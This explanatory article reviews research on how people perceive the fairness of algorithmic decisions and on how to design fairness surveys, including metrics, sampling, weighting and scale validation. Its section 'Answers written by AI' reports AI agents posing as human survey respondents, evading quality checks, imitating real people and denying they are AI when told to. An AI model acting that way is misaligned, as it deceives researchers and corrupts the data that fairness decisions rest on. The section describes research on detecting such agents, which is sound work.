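# User studies of perceived fairness, and their place in fairness by design

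## What perceived fairness is and why it is measured

Perceived fairness is a person's judgment of how fair a system, its procedure or its outcome is. Banks, courts, employers and universities use software to score people or make decisions about them, and over roughly the past decade researchers have asked people whether they find such software fair. Some respondents are decision subjects, the people the system makes decisions about, who may never operate it. Others are stakeholders in the wider sense, such as the loan officer who reads the score or the engineer who built the model. Many are members of the public with no connection to the system. Respondents' answers can inform fairness by design, the practice of treating fairness as a requirement at every stage of development instead of correcting the system after release.

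Computer scientists have mostly measured fairness by scoring the system itself. They use fairness metrics, which are formulas applied to a system's decisions, such as the gap in approval rates between groups. A system's score on a metric can differ from how fair people judge it to be. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case of a system that meets its technical requirements but still seems unjust to the people it affects. People may also accept a system that discriminates.

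### Two metrics and one loan example

Suppose that 100 people in group A apply for a loan and 60 of them would repay it. In group B another 100 people apply, and 40 would repay. Demographic parity is the metric that requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equal opportunity requires people who merit the favourable decision, here those who would repay, to receive it at equal rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the second as an improvement on the first. If Ŷ = 1 stands for an approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and G for the applicant's group, the two conditions are:

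- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The table applies them to three lending policies, on the assumption that the lender can foresee who will repay.

| Policy | Approvals, A and B | Repayers approved, A and B | Metric satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 60 and 40 | 60 of 60 and 40 of 40 | Equal opportunity |
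| Approve the 50 likeliest repayers in each group | 50 and 50 | 50 of 60 and 40 of 40 | Demographic parity |
| Draw 50 from each group by lot | 50 and 50 | about 30 of 60 and 20 of 40 | Both, on average |

Under the first policy, every repayer gets a loan, but group A receives 60 loans and group B 40. The second policy gives each group 50 loans, which violates equal opportunity. At least ten of group A's 60 repayers go without a loan, while group B has only 40 repayers, so at least ten of its loans go to people who will default. The lottery satisfies both metrics, but about 50 of its 100 loans go to people who will not repay them. Few lenders, and probably few applicants, would call that a good procedure.

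Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by picking qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, provided the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect forecast whenever repayment rates differ between groups. There is also a case for demographic parity. In *Fair Engineering of Machine Learning Systems*, Sengewald and Lackes (2022) ranked the applicants in a German credit dataset by a model's score and approved the top 100. Of the applicants over 25, 12% got a loan; of those aged 25 or under, 2% did. They point out that younger people may not yet have had the chance to build up the finances that help in a credit check. A metric that equates merit with repayment does not correct for that disadvantage.

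Both metrics are also what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning they depend only on the group, the decision and the outcome. Two banks with identical tables of approvals and repayments get identical scores, even if one relies on payment histories and the other on shopping habits, and even if only one explains its refusals.

### Four dimensions of fairness

Psychologists and management scholars had terms for what such a table leaves out long before anyone applied them to software. Jerald Greenberg introduced the idea of organisational justice in 1987 to describe how employees judge their employers' conduct. Researchers in that tradition now commonly distinguish four dimensions of it.

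Distributive fairness concerns who gets what. People may judge it by equity, which rewards contribution, by equality, or by need. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. Gerald Leventhal gave six criteria for it in 1980: consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation of the people concerned, and ethical conduct. Interpersonal fairness means respectful treatment, and informational fairness means an adequate and truthful explanation. Jason Colquitt found in 2001 that a model with all four types fitted employees' answers better than models with two or three.

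Suppose a bank turns down an applicant in group B who would have repaid. She may have a distributive complaint if the bank lent to someone with a worse record, a procedural one if it relied on a mistaken entry in her file and gave her no way to correct it, an interpersonal one if the clerk was contemptuous, and an informational one if the letter cited only "internal criteria". The two metrics address only the distributive complaint, and only partly, because they compare rates between groups and her group's rate may be good. They also leave out the need rule. Lindermayr and colleagues likewise note that formal metrics may fail to capture respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision.

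Definitions of these terms vary, so comparing studies requires checking how each one uses them. Some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" to mean only the choice of input features, such as whether a model may use race, and leave out consistency and appeal. The meaning of "interpersonal fairness" has also shifted as researchers have applied it to machines instead of managers, and some authors use it for a system that respects privacy and avoids protected data.

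### What the field had studied by 2022

In most quantitative studies, the researcher described a hypothetical case, such as a court using software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and asked participants how fair they found the process or the outcome, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. In a scenario experiment, also called a vignette study, the researcher varies details of the case to see which ones change the rating. Some studies asked a single question, while others adapted questionnaires that organisational researchers had based on the four dimensions and designed for decisions made by humans.

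*Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022) reviews 58 empirical studies of perceived fairness and groups them by what they examined: features of the algorithm, features of the person judging, comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers, and the consequences of using algorithms to make decisions. The counts and findings below come from the 2021 preprint of the same review, which covers 39 studies and gives more detail.

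Researchers studying the algorithm had mostly asked which distribution rule people prefer, and the answer varied between studies. In scenarios about criminal risk and skin cancer, demographic parity matched most participants' choices best. In two other studies, participants preferred dividing loan money between candidates in proportion to their repayment rates to dividing it equally. In a criminal justice study, people preferred equalising false positive rates (the share of harmless defendants whom the software flags as dangerous) to equalising accuracy. There was more agreement about inputs, where participants judged it fairer to use information relevant to the decision.

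Age, gender and education predicted ratings inconsistently. Political ideology and outcome favourability (whether the decision benefited the person judging its fairness) had a clearer influence. Fourteen studies compared algorithms with human decision-makers, with conflicting results. One explanation is that perceptions depend on the task. In an experiment by Min Kyung Lee, participants found human and algorithmic decisions equally fair for mechanical work such as scheduling, but preferred humans for tasks that seemed to need intuition.

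These findings came from a narrow range of studies. Of the 39, 23 took place only in the United States, and eleven dealt with criminal justice. *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence* (Van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves, 2023) examined 200 papers from two leading computing conferences and found the same American dominance among participants and authors. Most of the studies observed each participant only once, so they could not show whether a person's judgment changes with experience of a system.

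### Reasons for measuring perceptions

For public bodies, the first reason to measure perceived fairness is legitimacy. Courts and benefits offices make decisions about people who cannot go elsewhere, so they owe those people procedures they can recognise as fair. On this view, perceived fairness matters even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

Organisations also have a practical interest in acceptance. Starke and colleagues describe a survey on algorithmic university admissions in which students who found the procedure fair were less inclined to protest or leave the university. Those who found the outcomes fair were also less inclined to protest, and they thought better of the institution. In a hiring study, applicants who felt badly treated were more likely to consider suing. Both results concern what people said they would do. The link with trust is less certain. One group of researchers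 repeatedly found that perceived fairness raises trust in a recommendation, but another found no correlation. Some people reject a use of algorithms outright, and a better score on a fairness metric may do little to win them over. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that 56% of respondents found criminal risk assessment for parole unacceptable and 57% objected to automated screening of job applicants' résumés.

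Perceptions of fairness can also help developers choose between metrics. As the loan example shows, a developer often cannot satisfy two metrics at once without sacrificing accuracy, and mathematics does not determine which one to give up. Sengewald and Lackes reviewed the studies that compared metrics and counted how often each metric won. Demographic parity won four of seven comparisons, and equal false positive rates won five of six. The tally is weak evidence because a single study with many comparisons can dominate it, and because most of the studies gave participants no way to reject every option.

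The preference may not be for a metric at all. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about software that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants learned how accurate a model was when engineers trained it on each race separately, and then rated three candidate models for joint use. One gave both races the higher of the two accuracies, another gave both the average, and the last kept the original difference. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants favoured equal accuracy. When the separate models' accuracies differed by ten percentage points, the candidate that kept the difference got the highest average rating, although the first candidate would have raised one group's accuracy without lowering the other's. Participants seem to have taken the gap as a sign that cancer was harder to detect in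 one group, and to have judged the candidates against the original accuracies.

The result calls for caution because the lead over the first candidate was statistically weak, and 295 of the 380 people who began the survey dropped out or failed the quality checks. Most of those who remained rated their own knowledge of machine learning as above average. The study does make it plausible that people ask why groups differ before they decide whether equality is fair. The definitions of demographic parity and equal opportunity don't include the reasons for those differences.

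Finally, people notice harms that no one thought to measure. Sengewald and Lackes found a slight consensus across the literature that the human concept of fairness is much broader than current metrics. In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, participants asked to explain their ratings in their own words also mentioned the human side of decisions and the social impact of AI. In the bank example, the approval statistics may look excellent even though the applicant's file contains a mistaken entry that only she knows is wrong.

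### Approval is not fairness

The main objection is that a popular system may still be unfair. This point came up in a dispute over Delphi, a model that learned to make moral judgments from crowdsourced answers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that the average of many moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo, which does not make it correct. The paper calls deriving norms from this average "populism without democracy", since the people who supply the answers never get to debate the result. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as descriptive. They say it captures that people think abandoning babies is bad, which differs from claiming that abandoning babies is bad. Likewise, a high average on a fairness scale shows only that respondents, on average, consider the system fair.

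A good deal of evidence supports the objector. Starke and colleagues report a study in which people more readily accepted discriminatory outcomes from an algorithm than from a human. Because of outcome favourability, winners may also approve of a system however it treats the losers. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) gave more than 160 crowd workers four kinds of explanation for a model's decisions. They found that some kinds seemed inherently less fair, while others raised confidence in the algorithm's fairness. A company could therefore improve its fairness ratings by rewriting its explanations, without changing any decisions.

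An average rating can also hide disagreement between groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of all political leanings approved of algorithms that disregard group membership and condemned those that favour the privileged, but they disagreed about algorithms that favour historically marginalised groups. Liberals and racial minorities rated these as highly as the neutral ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as the discriminatory ones. Settling this disagreement by majority vote would let the larger group decide, even though the field's purpose is largely to protect minorities.

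Approval therefore cannot settle whether a system is fair, but several authors treat it as evidence. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, concede that normative conclusions are hard to draw from surveys, but hold that data on ethical preferences can inform decisions. *Descriptive AI Ethics* (2021) proposes that philosophers supply questions and hypotheses, researchers collect public opinion on them, and the answers then inform the normative argument.

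Lindermayr and colleagues go further, arguing that a fair system must pass both a formal check and an empirical one, based on how fair the people subject to its decisions judge it to be. If passing the empirical check means winning approval, any group that loses an unjust advantage can block the remedy, and the split over affirmative algorithms suggests that some would. Requiring judgments to be informed and well calibrated, as they do, reduces this problem but does not remove it. It seems safer to treat a low rating as a claim to investigate. How strong the evidence is depends on which dimension of fairness people are rating. An applicant is best placed to judge whether a bank's letter was insulting or impossible to understand. But she cannot see other people's approvals, so if she believes that the bank favours group A, someone has to check the bank's records, and a metric is the right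 tool for that.

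## Setting the purpose and choosing participants

The choice of participants for a fairness study depends on its purpose. A bank studying how applicants experience its loan software needs different participants and a different method from a bank still deciding which lending rule to build. Most studies have one of four purposes: evaluating an existing system, choosing between candidate rules, discovering concerns that nobody has listed, or explaining why people's views of fairness differ.

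### Matching methods and participants to the purpose

To evaluate an existing system, researchers should ask people whose cases it has already decided. If a bank uses the system to decide applications, they can draw a sample from the bank's records, send each applicant a questionnaire about their own case and interview some of those who reply. Refused applicants often don't respond, but the sample has to include them as well as approved applicants, because whether people were approved affects their ratings. A national opinion poll can't replace such a study, since few of its respondents will have dealt with the system.

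To choose between candidate rules, researchers describe the rules and their consequences, then ask participants to rate them in a scenario experiment or to pick one, with the option of rejecting them all. Participants should come from the population that would live under the rule, and the sample must be large enough to detect a difference between the options. For a court or benefits office, that population includes the citizens in whose name it acts.

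Researchers need interviews, workshops or open questions to discover concerns they haven't thought of, because a rating scale covers only the ones they have. For this purpose, the variety of participants matters more than their number. A dozen applicants with very different credit histories may reveal more than 500 similar ones, though researchers shouldn't use their answers to estimate how common a concern is in the population. Of the 39 studies in the preprint by Starke and colleagues, seven were purely qualitative and ten combined qualitative and quantitative methods.

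Asking an open question does not guarantee that a study will discover new fairness norms. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020) asked 51 healthcare workers what fairness meant to them in shift scheduling. Of these, 25 referred only to equality, 11 only to need and 11 to both. The researchers sorted the answers by need, equality and equity, so the tally shows how common those norms were but would miss a new one. The tally is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 63% for the share who mentioned only equality.

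To explain why people differ, a study must put the same cases to everyone and record the characteristics that might matter. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and Weller (2025), in *Dimensions of diversity in human perceptions of algorithmic fairness*, did this for bail decisions, recording both personal experience and demographics. A representative sample may not include enough people in each group. If 5% of adults have been through a bail hearing, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of them, and a percentage based on 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points. Deliberately recruiting 300 such people reduces the margin to about 6 points.

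### What different participants can know

| Participants | What they can judge | What they usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subjects | Whether the data about them was right, how the institution treated them, what the decision cost them | How others fared, how the model works |
| Operators, such as loan officers | How the system behaves over many cases, when staff override it | What happens to people after a refusal |
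| General public | Which uses and rules they would accept as citizens | What it is like to depend on the decision |
| Developers | Inputs, error rates, feasible alternatives | How a refusal letter reads to its recipient, which records are wrong |

All four groups may also have interests that affect their answers. A loan officer may fear that the software will replace her, or may defend it because she has relied on it for years. Developers are rating their own work. Members of the general public have less at stake, so they are more impartial but also less likely to think hard about the question.

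Decision subjects have the strongest claim to be consulted, but their ratings may rest on mistaken beliefs about the system. Lindermayr and colleagues hypothesise that people judge fairness mainly against their own idea of how a system works and which information it uses. For example, an applicant may call a bank's software unfair because she thinks it reads her social media posts. If it doesn't, the bank needs to improve its explanation rather than remove an input. A questionnaire should therefore record what participants believe about the system as well as how they rate it. Lindermayr and colleagues plan to interview caseworkers, applicants, citizens and developers about their beliefs and the inputs they consider legitimate, which would show where the groups' assumptions differ. Designers would still have to decide what to do when the groups want different things.

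Research on human-computer interaction usually calls its participants "users", and studies of fairness have inherited the word. It fits a passenger who orders a ride through an app that also sets her fare. In a bank, however, the user is the loan officer. The applicant never uses the software and may not know it exists. A team that plans "user research" may interview only loan officers, who can tell it whether the score is convenient but not whether the refusals are fair. It is safer to write "decision subject" or "operator" in the study plan, and to name the actual group, such as "people refused a loan in the past year".

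### How narrow the samples have been

*(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research* (Chien, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) examined 139 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at two leading conferences on AI ethics and fairness. The review included only papers with a formal definition of fairness, so its figures describe the authors and datasets behind fairness metrics, not survey participants. American institutions accounted for 78.0% of author affiliations, and 72.6% of the datasets came from the United States. Most papers reduced gender to female and male, and the most common way to categorize race was as Black or White. When a dataset had a third gender category, researchers generally left it out of the analysis. Nearly 90% of the papers did not define their group labels.

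These habits matter to survey researchers because the same labels tend to reappear in demographic questions. Chien and colleagues point out that the common age boundaries of 25 and 65 reflect American law and social arrangements. Sengewald and Lackes also split their German credit data at 25. The samples in perception studies were similarly narrow. Starke and colleagues found that most studies were done in the United States. Five were each done in a single European country, one in South Korea and one in China. Four covered several countries, and five did not report where their participants lived.

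Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, set out to study Bangladesh. Their bilingual survey, in Bangla and English, presents everyone with five everyday scenarios:

- A ride-sharing app charges you 320 taka and your friend 250 for the same trip.
- Beauty filters lighten your skin and reshape your face.
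- YouTube shows you advertisements for luxury goods and your friend ones for budget items.
- A learning platform offers you beginners' tutorials in data science, while a classmate gets advanced or unrelated material in another language.
- A language model answers a question about family values with individualism and leaves out respect for elders.

The researchers aimed to recruit 450 to 500 participants, at least a quarter of them rural, mainly through educational institutions, youth organisations and community centres. They were still collecting responses in August 2025. The paper gives no numerical results, so its preliminary finding that perceived harm, identity and transparency shape people's judgments is still a hypothesis. For now, the study's contribution is its questionnaire, which other researchers can reuse.

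Rasel and colleagues meant to include homemakers, informal workers and people over 55, yet they describe their participants as primarily university students. The questionnaire also suits students better than the wider group they planned to recruit. Its highest age band is "Above 30", its list of occupations has no entry for homemakers, and it offers only two genders although the recruitment plan has a third category. A student sample can show whether the same people judge fares and beauty filters differently. But because students are young, educated and mostly used to apps, it can't establish what Bangladeshis in general think. Rasel and colleagues say future studies need more rural and older people, people with disabilities and people with little digital experience.

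### Weighting and its limits

When a sample has too many people of one kind, researchers can count the others more heavily. Suppose that 70% of a panel is under 40 and gives a system a mean rating of 5, while the other 30% is older and gives it 3. If the population is evenly split between the two age groups, the calculation is:

- Raw mean: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4
- Weighted mean: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.0

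Each younger respondent now has a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The design effect measures this loss, and for n respondents with weights w it is approximately n × Σw² / (Σw)². Here it is 1.19, so 1,000 respondents give about the precision of 840 equally weighted ones. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre, reported a design effect of 1.37 and a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points for a survey of 500 American adults who had used language models. With that design effect, 500 respondents give about the precision of 365 equally weighted ones.

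Weighting cannot add people who are missing from the panel altogether, and it assumes that the older people on the panel resemble the older people who never joined. If half of the older population stays off the internet and would rate the system 2, the older group's true mean is 2.5 and the population's is 3.75, but the weighted result remains 4.0. Researchers also can't weight by a characteristic they didn't record, so the calculation above would be impossible with the Bangladeshi questionnaire, which groups everyone over 30 into a single "Above 30" band. If the study is meant to evaluate a bank's treatment of its applicants, the right population is those applicants, and weighting a general panel to match the census does not make it representative of them.

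### Answers written by AI

Weighting also depends on each respondent being a person who answers honestly. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an autonomous AI respondent whose answers were coherent enough to evade quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this is not evidence of such agents infiltrating panels on a large scale. They distinguish people who use a chatbot to help write their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that maintain an account on a managed panel without human help. Maintaining an account is much harder, because panel companies track identities, devices and behaviour over time. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a panel company, and another used to advise it.

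Estimates of how common agents are vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents recruited through ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, but around 16% of 400 from one other company. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed the AI tests, compared with 2.4% of verified humans tested in person. Some of those failures may come from careless people, who are probably rarer when a researcher is in the room. Both studies found large differences between suppliers, so the choice of supplier matters more than any overall rate.

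Chatbot assistance is easier to detect. Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They had no independent proof of who had used AI, but the flagged answers were longer, covered more themes, and resembled one another more closely. Flagged participants were also more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict data rules. A fairness survey with many such respondents could make a system look more acceptable than it is, whether a chatbot chose the ratings or the participants clicked at random.

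Agents that imitate particular people are harder to detect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, used three surveys that people had answered before 2020. A language model described the style, mood and concerns of each of several hundred respondents based on their answers, and an agent then completed the survey as that person. The agents' individual answers often read like human ones, and existing text detectors did little better than chance. Their full sets of answers differed more from those of people. In a survey on mental health, agents typically filled in ten open fields where people filled in two, and across the surveys the agents' answers were more uniform in length.

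Wang and colleagues combined these cues into a detector that needs only five answer sets known to be human. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of humans, it caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing methods. In a survey with 1,000 respondents, 100 of them agents, deleting every flagged response would remove about 28 agents and 45 people. Researchers should therefore use such a score to choose which responses to examine, not to delete responses automatically.

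Checks on the respondent's software look stronger. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* describes a test in which Prolific's authenticity check correctly classified 125 people and 125 runs by five agents. That result is compatible with the check wrongly flagging up to about 2.4% of people in general, and the article comes from the industry that sells the safeguards. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) recommends adding demanding reasoning problems, because models playing different people gave varied opinions but responded similarly to such problems. In a fairness study, those problems could drive away participants with little schooling, who are already underrepresented in samples.

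Simple requests for human answers are easy to add to a survey and sometimes work. Xu and Malkin ran three commercial browser agents 270 times in February 2026. Gemini's agent refused every survey. When the survey asked for human answers only, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. Agents that did finish a survey nearly always identified themselves as AI if asked, though a participant could instruct them to deny it. Blocking copy and paste was less useful. On Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave one-word or irrelevant answers when pasting was blocked.

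### Simulated participants

Some researchers use language models as participants on purpose. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), AI agents repeated a well-known experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, in which people considered four principles for distributing goods without knowing their own place in society. The researchers compared the agents' agreements with the human ones, and varied the model and the language of the agents' personas. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research* compares answers from 600 people in the United States and Egypt with 18 synthetic datasets from three models, with three levels of detail in the prompts. Researchers need to vary models and prompts like this because a match with one model and one prompt may be luck.

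Evidence from surveys contaminated with AI answers is a reason for caution about simulated participants. If AI answers resemble one another more than human answers do, simulated participants will show too little disagreement, and researchers need to see that disagreement to explain why people differ. The imitations by Wang and colleagues were convincing partly because each agent had a portrait drawn from a real person's answers to the same survey, and a researcher who already has those answers does not need the simulation. Simulated participants may help find confusing questions before a survey goes out, but they can't report how a bank treated them.

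## Writing questions and building rating scales

A fairness questionnaire usually produces a number, such as 3.8 out of 5, whose meaning depends on the wording of the questions. To build a rating scale, researchers define the concept, write items (the questions or statements that respondents rate) and pilot them on a small group. They then test which items belong together and whether the answers are consistent, and compare the scores with related measures. Most fairness studies skip several of these steps. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, reviewed 43 studies of perceived fairness and found only one that had even partly validated its measure.

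### Defining the concept and writing items

The definition has to state what respondents are judging. An applicant who calls a bank's software unfair may be judging her own refusal, the bank's use of software for such decisions, or the bank as a whole. Colquitt and Zipay (2015), in *Justice, Fairness, and Employee Reactions*, describe the same choice for studies of employees, who can rate a single event, several events together, or a supervisor or firm in general.

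The definition also has to separate rules from verdicts. In *Measuring Justice and Fairness* (2015), Jason Colquitt and Jessica Rodell distinguish descriptive perceptions of justice, meaning how far someone followed the rules for making decisions properly ("Did the bank use accurate information?"), from evaluative perceptions of fairness ("How fair was the decision?"). Researchers can ask either kind of question about a single dimension or about the whole experience. Colquitt and Zipay place the verdict "downstream" of the rules: an employee thinks better of her boss because she notices that he gathered accurate data for her appraisal. Researchers who ask both kinds of question can estimate which rules matter most to people. If they only average the rule questions, they assume that every rule counts equally.

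Each item should ask one thing about one object. Lima and colleagues asked how fair it was for job candidates that an algorithm made recommendations. That wording names the people affected and makes clear that the question is about using the algorithm at all. But one of the questionnaire's four statements about objectivity was that the recommendations were "reasonable and logical". A respondent who thinks it logical but unreasonable to reject everyone with a gap in their employment can't express that view. Some participants also rated how fair hiring or bail decisions in their country were in general. This baseline is useful because a low rating for bail software may only reflect a low opinion of bail decisions in general.

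The next step is content validation, which *Content Validation Guidelines* defines as gauging how adequately the items sample the content of a construct, the abstract concept behind a scale. Researchers give judges the definition and the items and ask how well they match. Including definitions of neighbouring concepts makes the test stricter, since an item that judges assign to trust doesn't belong in a fairness scale. For *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey of people who use language models for emotional support, researchers wrote a pool of items to measure perceived bias and had 20 experts from the target countries review it. The researchers then ran a pilot to check whether people understood the questions and how long the survey took.

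A bank could first test its questionnaire on about ten applicants who explain their answers aloud. It could then run a larger pilot, with 100 or more people, to find items that almost everyone answers the same way.

### Colquitt's measure and its transfer to algorithms

Many researchers adapt an existing scale instead of writing their own. Tolsdorf and colleagues counted 15 studies that did so, 12 of which drew on research about organisations. The standard measure in that field, published by Colquitt in 2001, has 20 items that all begin "To what extent". Beasley (2025), in *Finding the Fairness Formula*, prints all 20 items and reports that the measure has influenced more than 10,000 later studies.

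| Dimension | Number of items | Sample item | Difficulty with loan software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 7 | "Have those procedures been applied consistently?" | An applicant sees only her own case |
| Distributive | 4 | "Is your (outcome) justified, given your performance?" | A loan is not a reward for performance |
| Interpersonal | 4 | "Has (he/she) treated you with respect?" | It is unclear who "he/she" would be |
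| Informational | 5 | "Has (he/she) explained the procedures thoroughly?" | The bank, not the model, writes the letter |

Colquitt tested the measure in a university, where the outcome was students' grades, and with more than 300 employees of a car parts manufacturer, where it included pay and promotions. The four dimensions fitted both settings. *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice* (Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet, 2010) also found them in the public sector, along with signs of a separate factor for voice, the chance to be heard. This is good evidence that the scale works for people judging teachers and employers, but it doesn't show that the scale works for people judging software.

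The interpersonal items transfer worst. *Voice in the algorithmic era* asked gig workers to rate the statement "The gig platform treated me in a polite manner". A courier could be rating the app's notifications, the support staff or the algorithm that assigns orders. The original item about refraining from improper remarks is even less suitable for a credit model, which would get the top score simply because it makes no remarks. Both items make sense for a chatbot, which addresses people in sentences.

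Some informational items change their meaning when applied to software. Employees may appreciate a manager who tailors explanations to their needs, but a customer may see the same behaviour in software as profiling. The four distributive items measure fairness only as equity, meaning whether the outcome matches effort, work, contribution or performance. They don't capture the view of someone who thinks a hospital should allocate beds by need.

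The procedural items on voice transfer better. If a loan form has no field for comments, respondents should give a low score, and the bank can learn from that. Consistency is harder to judge, and people may fall back on their general beliefs about machines. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment in Germany and the United States in which participants rated algorithms as more consistent than human decision-makers but less personable. Averaging these ratings into one score could have hidden both differences.

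The scale also measures only how far people think a rule was followed and, as Colquitt (2015) points out, not how far it was violated. On the respect item, a blank form and an insulting letter could both get the lowest score. A researcher who adapts the measure should name the bank as the source of letters and treatment, add a few items about violations, and offer "does not apply" as an answer. Another option is to drop whole dimensions. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of job interviews with AI avatars, used only the procedural and distributive items. That avoided the awkward wording, but an avatar interviewer could well seem disrespectful, and neither set of items covers that.

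### One question or several

The table of studies in the 2021 preprint by Starke and colleagues shows how researchers had measured fairness up to then. Ten of the 39 studies used a single item, five with a five-point scale and five with a seven-point one. Fifteen used several items. The other 14 had no fairness rating because they relied on interviews, recorded preferences between algorithms or measured something else. The table names a source for the scale in nine of the 15 multi-item studies, and only one of those sources is Colquitt and Rodell.

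These counts depend on what qualifies as a single item. The text of the same preprint mentions seven single-item studies, and Tolsdorf and colleagues found 19 in their set of 43. The table lists two studies as single-item although they cover both distributive and procedural fairness, and they may have used one question for each.

A single question is quick to ask and easy to understand, and it suits the overall verdict. The largest study in the table, with 10,226 participants, used one. But a single answer is noisy, because people misread words or select the wrong option by accident, and these errors partly cancel out over several items. Noise also weakens correlations. Suppose the true correlation between perceived fairness and applicants' willingness to reapply is 0.5, and willingness is measured perfectly. A single fairness item with a reliability of 0.5 would show a correlation of about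 0.35 (0.5 × √0.5), and a scale with a reliability of 0.8 would show about 0.45.

A single item also can't show why people object. If applicants rate a bank's fairness 2 out of 5, the bank doesn't know whether to change its lending rule or its letters to applicants. A reasonable compromise is to ask for the overall verdict first, so that later questions don't influence it, then ask three or four questions about each dimension the bank could act on.

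### Testing the structure

Researchers who write items for four dimensions need to check whether respondents distinguish them. In exploratory factor analysis, they look for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and treat each group as a sign of an underlying factor. An item's loading measures how strongly it is related to a factor. Researchers then use confirmatory factor analysis to test a grouping specified in advance, preferably on new respondents, because a grouping found in one sample tends to fit that sample well.

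Tolsdorf and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis on ten chatbot items adapted from Colquitt and Rodell, using a sample of 122 Americans. They flagged pairs of items that correlated at 0.8 or more as redundant and pairs below 0.3 as poorly matched. They also flagged items with loadings under 0.4. The ten items worked adequately as one general scale but did not separate into the original dimensions. Tolsdorf and colleagues suspect that other studies using the same source have this problem undetected.

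The rewording may have contributed to this result. Colquitt's items refer to the procedure, the outcome or the person in charge, whereas eight of the ten chatbot items begin "Outcomes generated by AI chatbots". This changed accuracy from a feature of the procedure to a feature of the outcome. Respondents were also rating chatbots in general, so few could have had a particular decision in mind. A sample of 122 is small for this kind of analysis, so the result is a reason to test the structure in every new setting rather than proof that the four dimensions never apply to AI.

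Scales designed for technology can fail in the same way, even if they have been validated before. In the same pilot, a trust scale published with four factors showed only three, and an AI literacy scale did so badly that the researchers discarded it.

### Cronbach's alpha

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers can test it by repeating a question after a delay, but most report Cronbach's alpha instead, which needs only one round of answers. The standardised version depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r̄:

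α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give:

α = (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8

By convention, many researchers accept a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 or more. Alpha rises with the number of items, even if they are only loosely related. If the average correlation between items is 0.2, a scale with four items has an alpha of 0.5, and one with 20 items has an alpha of 0.83.

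For the same reason, a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose a 20-item scale has ten items on lending rules and ten on politeness. If items correlate at 0.5 within each set and at zero between the sets, the average correlation over all pairs is about 0.24 and alpha is 0.86. The scale looks reliable although it combines two unrelated opinions. *Voice in the algorithmic era* reports an alpha of 0.949 for its 20 items on four dimensions. The answers were therefore consistent overall, but alpha can't show whether gig workers distinguish the dimensions.

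Very high values can also mean that the items repeat each other. Lima and colleagues report 0.950 for their four objectivity statements. Rearranging the formula gives an average correlation between statements of about 0.83, above the threshold at which Tolsdorf and colleagues flag a pair of items as redundant.

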